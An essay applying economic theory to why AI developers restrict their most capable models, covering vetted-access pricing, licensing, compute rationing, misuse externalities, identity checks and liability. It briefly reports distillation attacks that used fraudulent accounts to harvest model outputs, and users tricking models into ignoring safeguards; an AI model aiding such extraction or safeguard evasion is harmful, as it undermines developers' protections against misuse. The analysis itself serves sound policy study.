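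Open-weight models are harder still for the theory to explain. Dubach found that Qwen 3.5-35B matched Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5 on selected benchmarks for $0.10 per million input tokens instead of $3, and yet Anthropic had not cut Sonnet's price to anything near that. whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, puts the usual discount at 90% for the same benchmark score, and estimates that open models still handle less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. (The share may have been higher at times: Bergemann and colleagues' slides cite figures that put it at nearly half in August 2025.)

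If buyers ranked models only by benchmark scores and price, a tenfold difference in price could not last. Either benchmarks don't measure something that customers value, such as reliability on long jobs, or many customers prefer a familiar supplier, as in economic models with brand loyalty. In both cases, a developer can lose its benchmark lead and still keep part of its price premium.

### What vetted customers pay

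In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, both priced at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Vetted customers therefore paid nothing extra to have the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, although security firms presumably valued this.

This is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic added the safeguards to sort its customers by willingness to pay. IBM charged more for its fast printer, whereas Anthropic gave up the chance to charge more for Mythos. List prices do not include private discounts, but a discount for vetted customers would make the premium negative.

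Other developers have priced their restricted versions differently. OpenAI charges $20 and $100 for GPT-6 Cyber, twice the price of GPT-6 Astra and two and a half times that of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. It does not say whether GPT-6 Cyber is the same underlying model as Astra, so the higher price could reflect higher costs. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Rosalind, its restricted model for the life sciences, the same as for GPT-6 Astra.

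Google lists its cybersecurity versions at the same price as the ordinary ones. Until the end of November, however, it refunded half the price of the ordinary Carbon and Argon models but not of the cybersecurity versions, so those cost twice as much in practice. It is therefore commercially possible to charge more for looser safeguards, and Anthropic seems to have chosen not to.

Anthropic did once charge more for restricted access, when there was no public version to compare it with:

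| Date in 2026 | Vetted version | Price, in / out | Public version | Price, in / out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 | none | – |
| June | Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 | Fable 5 | $10 / $50 |
| By early September | Mythos 5.1 | $10 / $50 | Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 |

(The price of Mythos 5.1 comes from eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*.)

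The price of the vetted tier fell by 68% in about seven months. Each cut came with a new model, and Anthropic may have made the newer models cheaper to run, which could explain the lower prices. Competition could also explain them, especially in November, when OpenAI was close behind.

Wider release is the third possible explanation, and it could have lowered the price in two ways. First, selling to the general public brought in customers who valued the model less than the first security partners did, which favours a lower price. Second, the public version, Fable 5, gave vetted customers an alternative. It performed about as well as Mythos 5 in sessions that triggered no safeguards, so a security firm could have used Fable at $10 for ordinary work and a Mythos priced at $25 only for hacking tasks.

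In June the model, the number of customers and the alternatives all changed on the same day. In November Anthropic changed the model again while competing with a strong rival. Four prices and two cuts are too few to work out how much of the fall each of these causes explains.

Before it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic extended access to Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Mythos Preview still cost more than twice as much as Fable 5 in June, which suggests that admitting more vetted customers had not brought its price close to the later level. The remaining possible explanations for the lower price are the public launch, lower running costs and competition. Separating them would require knowing Anthropic's cost of running each model, or observing a price cut when only one of the three had changed.

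## Why might a seller restrict its best model for commercial reasons?

A seller can profit from restricting its best model even if no customer would misuse it. It may want to sell an advantage to a few buyers, slow imitators, keep the model for its own products, save computing power or protect sales of an older model. Competition weakens most of these motives, because customers that one seller turns away can buy from another.

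### Selling an advantage to a few buyers

Unlike the buyers in the earlier theories, a company that uses AI to compete with other companies cares who else buys it, because a tool that all its rivals have gives it no advantage. In *How to License Intangible Property*, Katz and Shapiro (1986) studied how many licences a research laboratory should sell to firms that compete with one another. They found that the laboratory typically has less incentive to spread its invention than would be best for society.

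Suppose three translation agencies compete for the same clients, and a new AI model cuts the cost of a job from $8 to $4. The price of a job starts at $20 and falls by $1 for every thousand jobs the agencies supply each week. If the developer sells fewer than three licences, it auctions them.

| Agencies with the model | Weekly profit with it | Weekly profit without it | Most each buyer will pay | Developer's revenue |
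|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $9,000 | – | $0 |
| 1 | $36,000 | $4,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| 2 | $25,000 | $1,000 | $24,000 | $48,000 |
| 3 | $16,000 | – | $15,000 | $45,000 |

The developer earns the most by selling two licences. The third agency would pay $15,000 a week, and another copy costs nothing to make, but the developer refuses because a third licence would reduce the value of the other two.

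A developer can get more for a single licence by auctioning it than by posting a price. An agency earns $36,000 if it wins the auction and $4,000 if a competitor wins, so it will bid $32,000. If the developer posted a price instead, an agency could refuse and leave every agency earning $9,000, so it would pay only $27,000.

The agencies would have been better off if nobody had invented the model. Each used to make $9,000 a week. Now the winners each keep $1,000 after paying for their licences, and the loser also makes $1,000. Their clients gain because the price of a job falls from $11 to $9, but it would have fallen to $8 if the seller had sold three licences.

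A developer can also sell more licences than is best for society. Creane points out in *Socially excessive dissemination of patent licenses* that buyers pay partly for the chance to take customers from their competitors, which creates no value for society. If the model also cost each agency $30,000 a week to install and run, the developer could still sell one licence for $2,000, but the sale would reduce total surplus by $3,500.

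*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds that a model provider's profit always rises when its customers compete harder on quality. Stronger price competition can reduce that profit, because customers then spend less on adapting the model with their own data.

Exclusive access to a model loses its value if a second developer sells an equally good one, because customers who were shut out can buy that instead. A seller therefore has this reason to restrict its best model only if it has a clear lead. Signs of this motive would be a fixed number of licences, or a contract that forbids the developer to supply a customer's competitors.

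Anthropic's vetted tier does not look like this, because Anthropic said when it launched Mythos 5 that it would keep adding partners and let security organisations apply. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, has made Claude the default model in its products, according to the investor Tunguz. But this is a case of a customer favouring one supplier, and the arrangement does not stop Anthropic from serving Salesforce's competitors.

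### Slowing down imitators

Selling a model also lets rivals collect its answers and train on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

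Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this accusation, but the American government makes it too. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. They conclude that distillation makes developing a leading model much faster and cheaper.

Fable 5 was supposed to resist distillation by passing suspected requests to the older Opus 4.8 and telling the user. If the agencies are right, Moonshot still got enough answers to be useful. The agencies recommend a less open defence, subtly altering the answers to make them less useful as training data. The suspected imitator would then unknowingly pay for a degraded version.

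A vetted tier seems to protect a model better from distillation. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. But restricting a model for this reason alone would be expensive. Suppose a developer sells its best model to everyone and earns $300 million a month until a rival matches it three months later, for a total of $900 million. If vetted customers brought in a fifth as much each month, the developer would need a lead of 15 months to earn the same.

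Rivals might well catch up soon even without copying the model. Goldstein and Salib argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but that training an equally good one six months later is cheap, partly because training methods keep improving. If they are right, withholding a model extends the seller's lead only a little.

More imitators make copying a greater threat, which gives a seller more reason to withhold its best model. But when several developers sell comparable models, one developer gains little by withholding its own, because imitators can train on another's. The agencies' list of copied models includes versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, so imitators already use several sources.

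A developer worried mainly about copying would limit how much output each customer can get, hide the model's reasoning and close suspicious accounts, regardless of what customers ask about. It would have no reason to stop a hospital from asking a few questions about viruses.

### Keeping the model for itself

A developer can use a model in-house and also sell it, since a copy costs almost nothing. The two conflict when customers would use the model to compete with the developer's own products, or when in-house use and sales need the same computers.

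Arora and Fosfuri (2003), in *Licensing the market for technology*, examined the first conflict by asking why companies license technology to firms that will then compete with them. A licence brings in a fee, but the new competitor lowers prices and takes customers. Suppose a single firm in a market would make a profit of $36 million, two firms would make $16 million each, three would make $9 million each and four would make $5.8 million each. Suppose also that a licensor can collect its licensee's whole profit as a fee.

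A firm that is alone in the market earns $36 million, but would earn only $32 million if it licensed one competitor, so it refuses. With two owners of rival technologies, each earns $16 million if neither licenses a newcomer, but either can earn $18 million by being the only one to do so. The licensor gains because the other owner bears part of the loss from the added competition. If both sell a licence, each earns only $11.5 million, but neither wants to stop alone because it would then earn $9 million.

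Competition therefore pushes owners to put their technology on the market, even though they would prefer that they all hold it back. Fosfuri (2006) applies the same reasoning to the chemical industry and argues that owners license more aggressively when there are several of them.

Several conditions limit this result. In the working-paper version, Arora and Fosfuri (1999) find that when licensing is costly to arrange, two outcomes can be stable, one where every firm licenses and one where no firm does because no others do. They also find less licensing where products differ more, since a licensee then competes mainly with the firm that licensed it. In chemicals, they observed many licences for standard products such as industrial gases and few for pharmaceuticals.

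The size of a developer's lead also matters. *On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models two producers and finds that the owner of a major innovation will not license it to the other, although equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones. A developer far ahead of its rivals may therefore behave like a monopolist, while one slightly ahead has more reason to sell.

Refusing to sell to a customer may achieve little when the customer has alternatives. According to Tunguz, OpenAI cut off the coding tool Cursor on November 12, after SpaceX bought the company that makes it. OpenAI cited past breaches of contract by Elon Musk's companies. Whatever its motive, Cursor kept access to leading models. OpenAI's models had handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic increased Cursor's allocation of Claude the same day.

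Anthropic's own drug research is a more troubling case. Anthropic reported in June that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. They found strong candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they targeted, and the company was investigating these further. Meanwhile, the public version passed most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, so most drug companies could not buy a capability that Anthropic was using itself. Anthropic planned to admit a small number of outside researchers, which would reduce but not remove this advantage.

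There is much less evidence about models that developers have not released at all because published scores don't show when a laboratory first had a model capable of them, as Raschka warned. To find out whether in-house use delays sales, an outsider would need to know when the developer began using each model and how it divides its computing power between research and customers.

Competition makes in-house research more valuable, since faster research may put a seller ahead in the next generation of models, but it also makes the need for sales revenue more urgent. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the best model speeds up research.

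### Rationing scarce computing power

When demand exceeds supply, AI developers often limit use rather than raise prices like the sellers in economics textbooks, partly because subscribers pay nothing extra for each additional question.

Suppose a plan costs $200 a month and has 100 subscribers. Half of them each use computing power that costs the developer $60 a month, and would leave if the price went above $250. The other half each use $500 worth and would stay at any price up to $450. Raising the price to $300 drives away the light users but reduces total use by only 11%, and the developer's monthly loss grows from $8,000 to $10,000. Charging for each use or capping use works better because it affects the heavy users, who cause the shortage.

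Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge credits for its use. The change is a price increase for heavy users, although Anthropic presented it as a way to manage capacity.

Anthropic suspended Fable in mid-June because of an American export order and restored it on July 1. In December it still capped Fable use even on its most expensive plans, which suggests that computing power was scarce. A shortage could also explain why Anthropic left Fable out of the Pro allowance, but leaving it out would also encourage keen users to upgrade.

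OpenAI rationed access more bluntly. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and eight days later *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 plan, even though it had increased its computing power 9.5-fold since 2023. *OpenAI призупиняє підписки Pro через попит на Astra* (Сизов, 2026) reports that this plan put the most strain on OpenAI's systems, and that the company prioritized service for existing customers. New customers could still buy cheaper plans or pay by the token.

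OpenAI could have charged newcomers more, but if it expected the shortage to be brief, a higher price might have driven away customers who would otherwise have stayed for years. A monopolist would worry less about this, because its customers would have nowhere else to go. Competition can therefore make a developer ration its model when a monopolist would raise the price. Competition also worsens the shortage if it leads each developer to use more of its computers to train the next model.

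If a seller limits access because computing power is scarce, the limit should affect heavy users whatever they are working on. In August OpenAI restored a limit on how much ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use its coding tools in five hours. Goel (2026), in *OpenAI abruptly restores harsh 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus*, reports that subscribers who reached the limit could wait or buy credits. OpenAI did not need to know who they were or what they were building. The vetting of Mythos customers does not fit this pattern, because background checks save no computing power.

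### Protecting the sales of older models

A company that already sells a successful model loses some of that model's sales when it launches a better one. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that this can give a monopolist less incentive to innovate than a competitive firm, which economists call the replacement effect.

Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million from its current model and would earn $200 million if it added one twice as good, a gain of $100 million. A newcomer that built the better model would have no old sales to lose, but it would have to compete with the monopolist's current model. If buyers' taste for quality were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and serving each customer cost nothing, the newcomer would earn about $131 million. If the better model cost $120 million to develop, the newcomer would therefore build it and the monopolist wouldn't.

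Whether a newcomer gains more than a monopolist from introducing a better model depends on who sells the older one. *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* (Moresi and Schwartz, 2023) describes a result by Greenstein and Ramey: if many firms already sell the old product at cost, an innovator gains no more from a higher-quality product than a monopolist would. In the example, both would gain $100 million. A newcomer has the stronger incentive only when the old product still sells at a price above cost.

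The threat of entry can make a monopolist eager to build a better model that it would otherwise be reluctant to build. In the example, the newcomer's arrival would reduce the monopolist's profit from $100 million to $16 million. If the monopolist built the model first, its profit would be $200 million. It would therefore gain $184 million by moving first, more than the $131 million the newcomer would gain. Moresi and Schwartz attribute this argument to Gilbert and Newbery.

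Goldstein and Salib, drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, argue that some market power can encourage innovation, because a company needs to expect a profit from a new model before it will invest. Arrow's argument is compatible with this, because it concerns profit from the old model, which discourages a company from replacing it.

The replacement effect explains why a developer might not build a better model, but it does not explain well why a developer would withhold one it has already built. Once the monopolist in the example has paid for development, it earns $100 million more by selling the better model than by withholding it.

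It would be evidence of this motive if a developer with a secure lead waited a long time between models, then released one as soon as a rival appeared. Developers' behaviour in 2026 looks different. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November, and advertised how close the cheaper Opus 5 came to Fable 5.

### Is safety a pretext?

Developers have many reasons besides safety to restrict their models, so it is reasonable to suspect that they use safety as an excuse. Tunguz argues that laboratories are choosing partners and shutting out rivals, so that "Access, not price, is the new scarcity at the frontier." Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj's *Old Moats for New Models* includes expertise in AI safety among the assets that can help early leaders entrench their position. A rule that only companies with such expertise may sell powerful models would protect the companies that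 already have it.

Critics can also point to Anthropic's safeguards, which cover distillation alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, because preventing distillation protects Anthropic's sales too. The company's complaint to American lawmakers about copying was also partly commercial. According to Lawfare, it wrote in a letter that copying turns American investment into a "massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors".

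Anthropic replies that copying is dangerous in itself, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It says its experiments show that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either subject. If that is right, there are both commercial and safety reasons to restrict access, and outsiders can't tell from the restriction alone which of them persuaded the company.

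For biology, Anthropic has a more direct argument for vetting. It describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, which could lead to medicines or weapons. Its safeguards allowed most of this work because they were built to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that software cannot reliably judge a skilled user's intentions from their questions alone, and that a developer must know who is asking. This is a good reason for a vetted tier, but it leaves open how many researchers Anthropic should admit.

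Prices and the choice of customers could help distinguish the two explanations. A developer that wants to sell exclusivity would likely charge more for the restricted version, but Anthropic charges the same for both versions. A developer protecting its own products would likely refuse competitors even when they pose little danger, and accept riskier customers who do not compete with it. A list of rejected applicants with the reasons for each decision would be a good test, but outsiders could probably see that list only through a regulator or an auditor.

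The subjects a restriction covers are also evidence of its motive. A developer with commercial motives would restrict the most valuable uses, such as coding or financial analysis, but Anthropic sells Fable to everyone for both. The restriction on biology is harder to interpret, because Anthropic has its own drug candidates. It would look more commercial if the company kept turning away qualified drug researchers after finding a safe way to serve them.

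If a developer stops restricting its model after a rival releases an equally capable one, that is only limited evidence that the restriction was commercial. A developer that restricted its model for profit would have little left to protect, but one concerned about safety might also give up, since dangerous customers could go to the rival.

Commercial motives do not explain well why Anthropic restricts the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and its successors. Anthropic refuses willing buyers, charges those it accepts no more, and sells the rest of the model to everyone. Mythos Preview is a harder case. Anthropic withheld it from the public in the spring, even for harmless uses, and says that its safeguards were not ready. A shortage of computing power would have led to the same restriction and might also explain the model's high price. Records of Anthropic's spare computing capacity that spring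 would help show whether it could have served the public at all.

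## What changes when some buyers would misuse the best version?

If a sale harms outsiders, a seller may have a reason to refuse a customer who offers the full price. But that reason is financial only if the seller has to pay for some of the harm. Otherwise, both a monopolist and competing firms keep selling the best version to whoever values it most.

### Adding harm to the example

In the earlier example, buyers' types run evenly from 0 to 1, and a version of quality q costs q²/2 to supply. Now suppose that each sale also causes average damage of h to outsiders for every unit of quality. A planner who counted this damage as a cost would give a buyer of type θ quality

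q = θ − h

and would give nothing to buyers whose type is below h. If h is 0.3, the keenest buyer gets quality 0.7 instead of 1.

Sellers who pay for none of the damage have no reason to change what they sell, so competing firms still supply quality θ and a monopolist still supplies 2θ − 1. After subtracting the damage, total surplus is 1/6 − h/2 under competition and 1/8 − h/4 under monopoly. The monopolist does half as much damage because it sells half as much quality in total. When h exceeds 1/6, society is better off with the monopolist.

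If the law makes sellers pay for all the damage, each unit of quality costs them h more. Competing firms then supply θ − h, as the planner would. The monopolist supplies 2θ − 1 − h, but the keenest buyer gets 1 − h in both cases. The table shows total surplus after damage.

| Harm per unit, h | Competition, sellers don't pay | Monopoly, seller doesn't pay | Competition, sellers pay | Monopoly, seller pays |
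|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.122 | 0.091 |
| 0.3 | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | −0.083 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.016 |

Making competing firms pay for the harm always helps. Making the monopolist pay reduces total surplus unless h is above about 0.38, because the monopolist was already selling too little to most buyers and now sells even less. The economist James Buchanan made the general point in 1969. A textbook chapter, *Market Structure and Externalities*, illustrates it with a polluting paper mill, where a tax equal to the harm corrects a competitive market but not a monopoly.

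This defence of monopoly does not apply to the best version. When h is 0.3 and the monopolist doesn't pay, it gives the keenest 30% of buyers more quality than the planner would and the next 40% less. It holds quality down only in the middle and lower part of the market. The keenest buyer still gets quality 1, as under competition, unless the seller is made to pay.

### When only the best version is dangerous

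A model that writes slightly better emails probably does no more harm than its predecessor, so harm may begin only at some level of quality. Suppose it begins at a quality of 0.8. If sellers don't pay for the harm, they supply dangerous versions to 20% of buyers under competition and 10% under monopoly.

Halving the number of dangerous sales halves the damage if each sale adds a little, as with petty fraud. It helps much less if a single customer could cause a disaster. Suppose a market has 1,000 potential buyers, and each one who gets a dangerous version has a 1% chance of causing the disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is 87% under competition, with 200 dangerous sales, and 63% under monopoly, with 100.

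Making the seller pay for the damage has a much larger effect. At competitive prices, the keenest buyer gains 0.50 from quality 1 and 0.48 from quality just below 0.8, so the dangerous versions, those at or above 0.8, are worth only 0.02 more to that buyer. If the seller has to pay for damage that averages more than 0.02 per dangerous sale, competing firms stop selling those versions. A monopolist does too, because selling them earns it at most 0.02 more.

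### Why a higher price does not keep misusers out

So far we have assumed that every buyer is equally likely to do harm. In practice a few customers would do most of the harm, and a seller might hope that a high price would deter them.

Suppose 1,000 firms value a model at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $1,000 a month. Ten criminals would each pay up to $5,000 a month for it and use it to do $20,000 of damage a month. Supplying each customer costs $200 a month. At a price of $200, 800 firms and all ten criminals buy, so criminals make up 1.2% of customers. A monopolist would charge $605. About half of those 800 firms would then stop buying, but all ten criminals would still buy, and their share of customers would rise to 2.5%. At any price between $1,000 and $5,000, criminals are the only customers.

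Raising the price works only against misusers who care less about the product than honest customers do, such as a bored teenager.

If sellers have to pay for the damage, they must recover $200,000 a month from their customers. Spread over 810 customers, that raises the price by $247, to $447. About a third of the firms then stop buying, so the price for the remaining customers rises to $555, then $640, then $740. It never settles, because no price brings in enough money to cover both the supply costs and the damage, and sellers stop offering the version.

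A monopolist would also withdraw the best version, because the most it could earn from that version, before paying for any damage, is about $164,000 a month. If each criminal does more than about $16,400 of damage, neither a monopolist nor competing sellers would offer it. If each did only $10,000 of damage, competing sellers could stay in business at a price of $352.

Liability can thus end a market even when its benefits exceed the damage. At the original price of $200, the firms together gained $320,000 a month, more than the $200,000 in damage. (This excludes the criminals' gains.) The firms would pay to be rid of the criminals, but they can't do that through a price list.

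### What insurance markets show

In Mussa and Rosen's theory, the cost of a sale depends only on the version sold. In insurance it also depends on the buyer, since a careless driver costs an insurer more than a careful one with the same policy. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) showed in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* how much this difference matters when customers know their own risk and insurers don't.

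In a simple example, an insurer fully covers equal numbers of safe drivers, who have a 10% chance of a $10,000 loss, and risky drivers, who have a 30% chance. It breaks even at a premium of $2,000. But a rival can offer $8,000 of cover for $1,450. Safe drivers would save $550 and expect to bear only $200 more in losses, so most of them switch. Risky drivers would expect to bear $600 more, so they stay. The rival expects to pay out only $800 per safe driver, while the first insurer is left mostly with risky drivers, who cost it $3,000 each.

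A single policy for everyone therefore cannot last. If the market settles, risky drivers get full cover at a high price, and safe drivers accept partial cover because it is the only way to show they are safe. Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that the market may never settle, particularly when there are few risky drivers, because a new shared policy can then undercut the separate ones. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) developed a model of competition with hidden risks partly to deal with this problem.

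Similar sorting could protect some buyers of AI models from paying for misuse. Honest customers who don't need a dangerous skill can choose a cheaper version without it. Misusers want the skill, so they won't choose that version. The price of the version with the skill then has to cover the damage its customers do. Security firms need this version for the same abilities that attract criminals, so offering different versions cannot separate these two groups.

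Harvard University's health insurance shows how quickly a top tier can collapse. In 1995 Harvard began paying the same amount towards every plan instead of subsidising the most generous one. Cutler and Reber (1998), in *Paying for Health Insurance*, found that younger and healthier employees were most likely to leave the generous plan. Those who left at the end of 1995 had cost 20% less than the plan's average, and those who stayed had cost 11% more. The insurer raised its premium by about 16% after inflation, and more people left.

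| Year | Extra cost of the generous plan to a family | Share of employees in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | about $500 | about 20% |
| 1996 | about $2,000 | 8% |
| 1997 | discontinued | – |

Cutler and Reber estimate the loss at 2% to 4% of what Harvard had been spending on health insurance. Competition also cut the premiums Harvard paid by 5% to 8%, but most of that saving came out of insurers' profits, so society as a whole gained little. As a remedy, they propose that the employer contribute more for people who are likely to be ill.

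Insurers automatically bear the cost of expensive patients, but a top tier of AI models can collapse in this way only if the seller has to pay for misuse. The remedy also differs, since nobody wants to subsidise criminals' access.

### What an identity check is worth

Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if risky customers admitted that they were risky, safe customers would be better off and nobody would be worse off. An identity check is meant to get the same information without relying on customers' honesty.

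In the example with ten criminals, suppose a perfect check costs $50 per customer. Sellers can then charge $250 without having to pay for any damage. The model returns to the market, 750 firms buy it, and together they gain about $281,000 a month.

Real checks make mistakes. Let m be the share of misusers among applicants, D the damage each would do, and c the share of them that the check catches. Let e be the share of honest applicants whom it wrongly refuses, and v what each of those loses. Compared with selling to everyone, a check costing k per applicant is worth running if

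k < mcD − (1 − m)ev

If the check catches eight of the ten criminals, it prevents $160,000 of damage. If it also turns away 5% of the 800 honest firms, they lose $16,000 in total. The net benefit is $144,000, so the check is worth running if it costs less than about $178 for each of the 810 applicants. A more expensive check could still make sense if the alternative is to sell to nobody.

The formula determines when a check is good for society, not when a seller will pay for one. A seller that bears none of the damage only loses money by checking, and under competition a rival that doesn't check can undercut it. A seller that bears the damage has a reason to check when its rivals do, because otherwise it would get the criminals they refuse.

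Checks also reduce demand from honest buyers. In the example where harm begins at quality 0.8, a perfect check costing 0.005 per customer, 1% of the price of the best version, halves the number who want a dangerous version. Those who drop out would gain so little over the best safe version that even this small cost outweighs the benefit. A small vetted tier does not necessarily mean, then, that the seller has been too strict.

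### Earning money by not selling

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. Several countries wanted nuclear material or weapons. The United States and Russia had no use for Ukraine's missiles but feared that someone else might get them. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling them.

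*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies a seller with one item and several possible buyers, each of whom suffers if another gets it. The numbers below are invented.

| If the owner is | Value to the owner | Harm to A | Harm to B | Harm to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | – | 8 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 7 | – | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 6 | – |

Country A's worst outcome is that B gets the weapon, in which case A would lose 7. In their own worst outcomes, B would lose 8 and C would lose 6. The seller promises to sell to nobody if all three pay, and warns each country that if it refuses, the weapon will go to the owner it fears most. Each then pays up to its worst-case loss, and the seller collects 21 in total.

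If the seller sold to A instead, A would pay 17, which is the weapon's value of 10 plus the 7 A would lose if B had it. But B and C would pay nothing, because A owning the weapon is their worst outcome. In general, the seller earns most by selling to nobody if, whoever owned the item, the total harm to the others would exceed its value to the owner.

The seller usually doesn't know how much harm a buyer would do. Jehiel and colleagues work out a case with two buyers, whose valuations and harm to each other vary independently between 0 and 1. The possible harm raises the seller's best minimum price from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the chance of a sale from 75% to 44%. Even a buyer with no chance of getting the item pays 3/8, because the other buyer would get it if they refused to take part.

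In that case the seller responds only to the average harm. It will sell to a high bidder who would do far more damage than average, because a bid shows how much a buyer wants the item but not what the buyer would do with it. The example with the criminals shows the same weakness.

An AI developer would struggle to get paid for withholding a model the way Ukraine was paid for giving up its weapons. Cyberattacks have millions of possible victims, and a threat to release a dangerous model because one hospital had not paid would not be believable or, presumably, legal. A government could pay on everyone's behalf, but it would need to confirm that the developer was keeping its promise, which is harder for software than for missiles. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can make a binding commitment, which Ukraine did by destroying its weapons.

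### Removing only the dangerous skill

Most customers have little use for a model's ability to break into computers, so removing that ability alone would affect them little. Treating quality as a single scale rules out this option, because a seller could then make a model safe only by making it worse at everything.

Suppose 970 ordinary firms each value a model at $1,000 a month, including $20 for its hacking skill. Another 30 customers are security firms, which each value the hacking skill at $800 a month and the rest of the model at $1,000. If the seller could make the model safe only by removing the hacking skill and also cutting the value of everything else by $400 per customer, the customers would lose about $443,000 a month in total. If the seller could remove the skill alone, they would lose about $43,000. More than half of that smaller loss falls on the security firms, and the seller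 can reverse it by offering them the skill through a vetted tier. The seller then needs to check 30 customers instead of 1,000, and the tier is worthwhile as long as checking costs less than $800 a month per customer.

The pressure on this arrangement comes mainly from the security firms and from criminals. Competition for ordinary customers adds little, because a rival that also offered them the hacking skill could charge only $20 more for it.

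*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from earlier research that removing an ability from a model that has already acquired it is extremely hard. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, but a filter strict enough to catch all of it would also remove useful knowledge.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a way to improve this trade-off. During training, the method steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into particular parameters, which the developer can then remove. The test removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For the same loss of biology, this model kept more of its other knowledge than models trained without biology articles, or without those and articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Commercial models differ greatly from one trained on Wikipedia, and skills such as programming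 and hacking may overlap more than encyclopedia subjects do.

If a dangerous skill is too entangled with the rest of the model to remove, a developer can instead block the answers that use it. This also keeps most of the model's value for ordinary customers, but anyone who gets past the block can still use the skill.

### Defenders need the best version too

Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can exploit it or get it fixed. A fix protects many people who never paid for the model, and h is the damage to outsiders minus such benefits. If the benefits exceed the damage, h is negative, and even competing firms sell too little quality.

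This is a strong argument against withholding a model from everyone. It is weaker against a vetted tier, which lets defenders in, though it means that wrongly refusing them costs society more. If each of the 800 firms in the earlier example also prevented $250 of damage to others, turning away 40 of them would cost society $26,000 instead of $16,000. The check would still be worth running if it cost up to about $165 per applicant. Small organisations are probably the most likely to lose out, since a hospital with one computer technician may need the model as much as a security company does but find it harder to prove it can be trusted.

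### Harm that nobody can trace

To make sellers pay, somebody must show which model a criminal used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that liability cannot work for AI agents without a record of the decisions and actions that led to the harm, because several companies and systems may have contributed to it.

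When victims can trace only part of the damage, liability lowers the quality of the top tier by proportionally less. If h is 0.3 but victims can trace only a third of the damage, the seller expects to pay 0.1 per unit, and the keenest buyer gets quality 0.9 instead of 0.7. Courts could in theory make up for this by tripling the damages in the cases victims do trace.

Tracing the harm may not be enough to win a lawsuit. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that a developer could blame a user who tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards. The developer would have to identify the user, prove the trick and possibly show that its safeguards were sufficient. Under the English *Bolam* rule, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that responsible colleagues accept and that stands up to logical scrutiny. If most developers sold a dangerous version to everyone, each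 could cite the others' practice in its defence.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers from negligence claims and similar lawsuits over their users' misuse. One variant would protect them fully only when property damage is below a limit such as $500 million. Developers would then pay only for the largest disasters, which they are least able to afford.

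### Sellers with too little to lose

A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. An accident would cost the company at most $100 million, so it may build a plant that it shouldn't and spend too little on safety.

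Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes companies that cannot pay damages from those that courts never identify. The distinction matters because raising damages to make up for untraced harm does nothing if the company already cannot pay.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. Vetting customers would cost the developer $150 million a year and halve that chance, saving society an expected $500 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in assets would be liable for any disaster but could lose no more than it owns, so vetting would save it only $100 million a year, less than the vetting costs. It would need more than $30 billion in assets for vetting to be worth the cost.

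A negligence rule that excuses developers that vet their customers would make vetting pay, because the same developer would avoid its whole expected cost of $200 million a year. Shavell shows that negligence rules generally give companies with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful. For AI, this depends on courts treating vetting as part of proper care.

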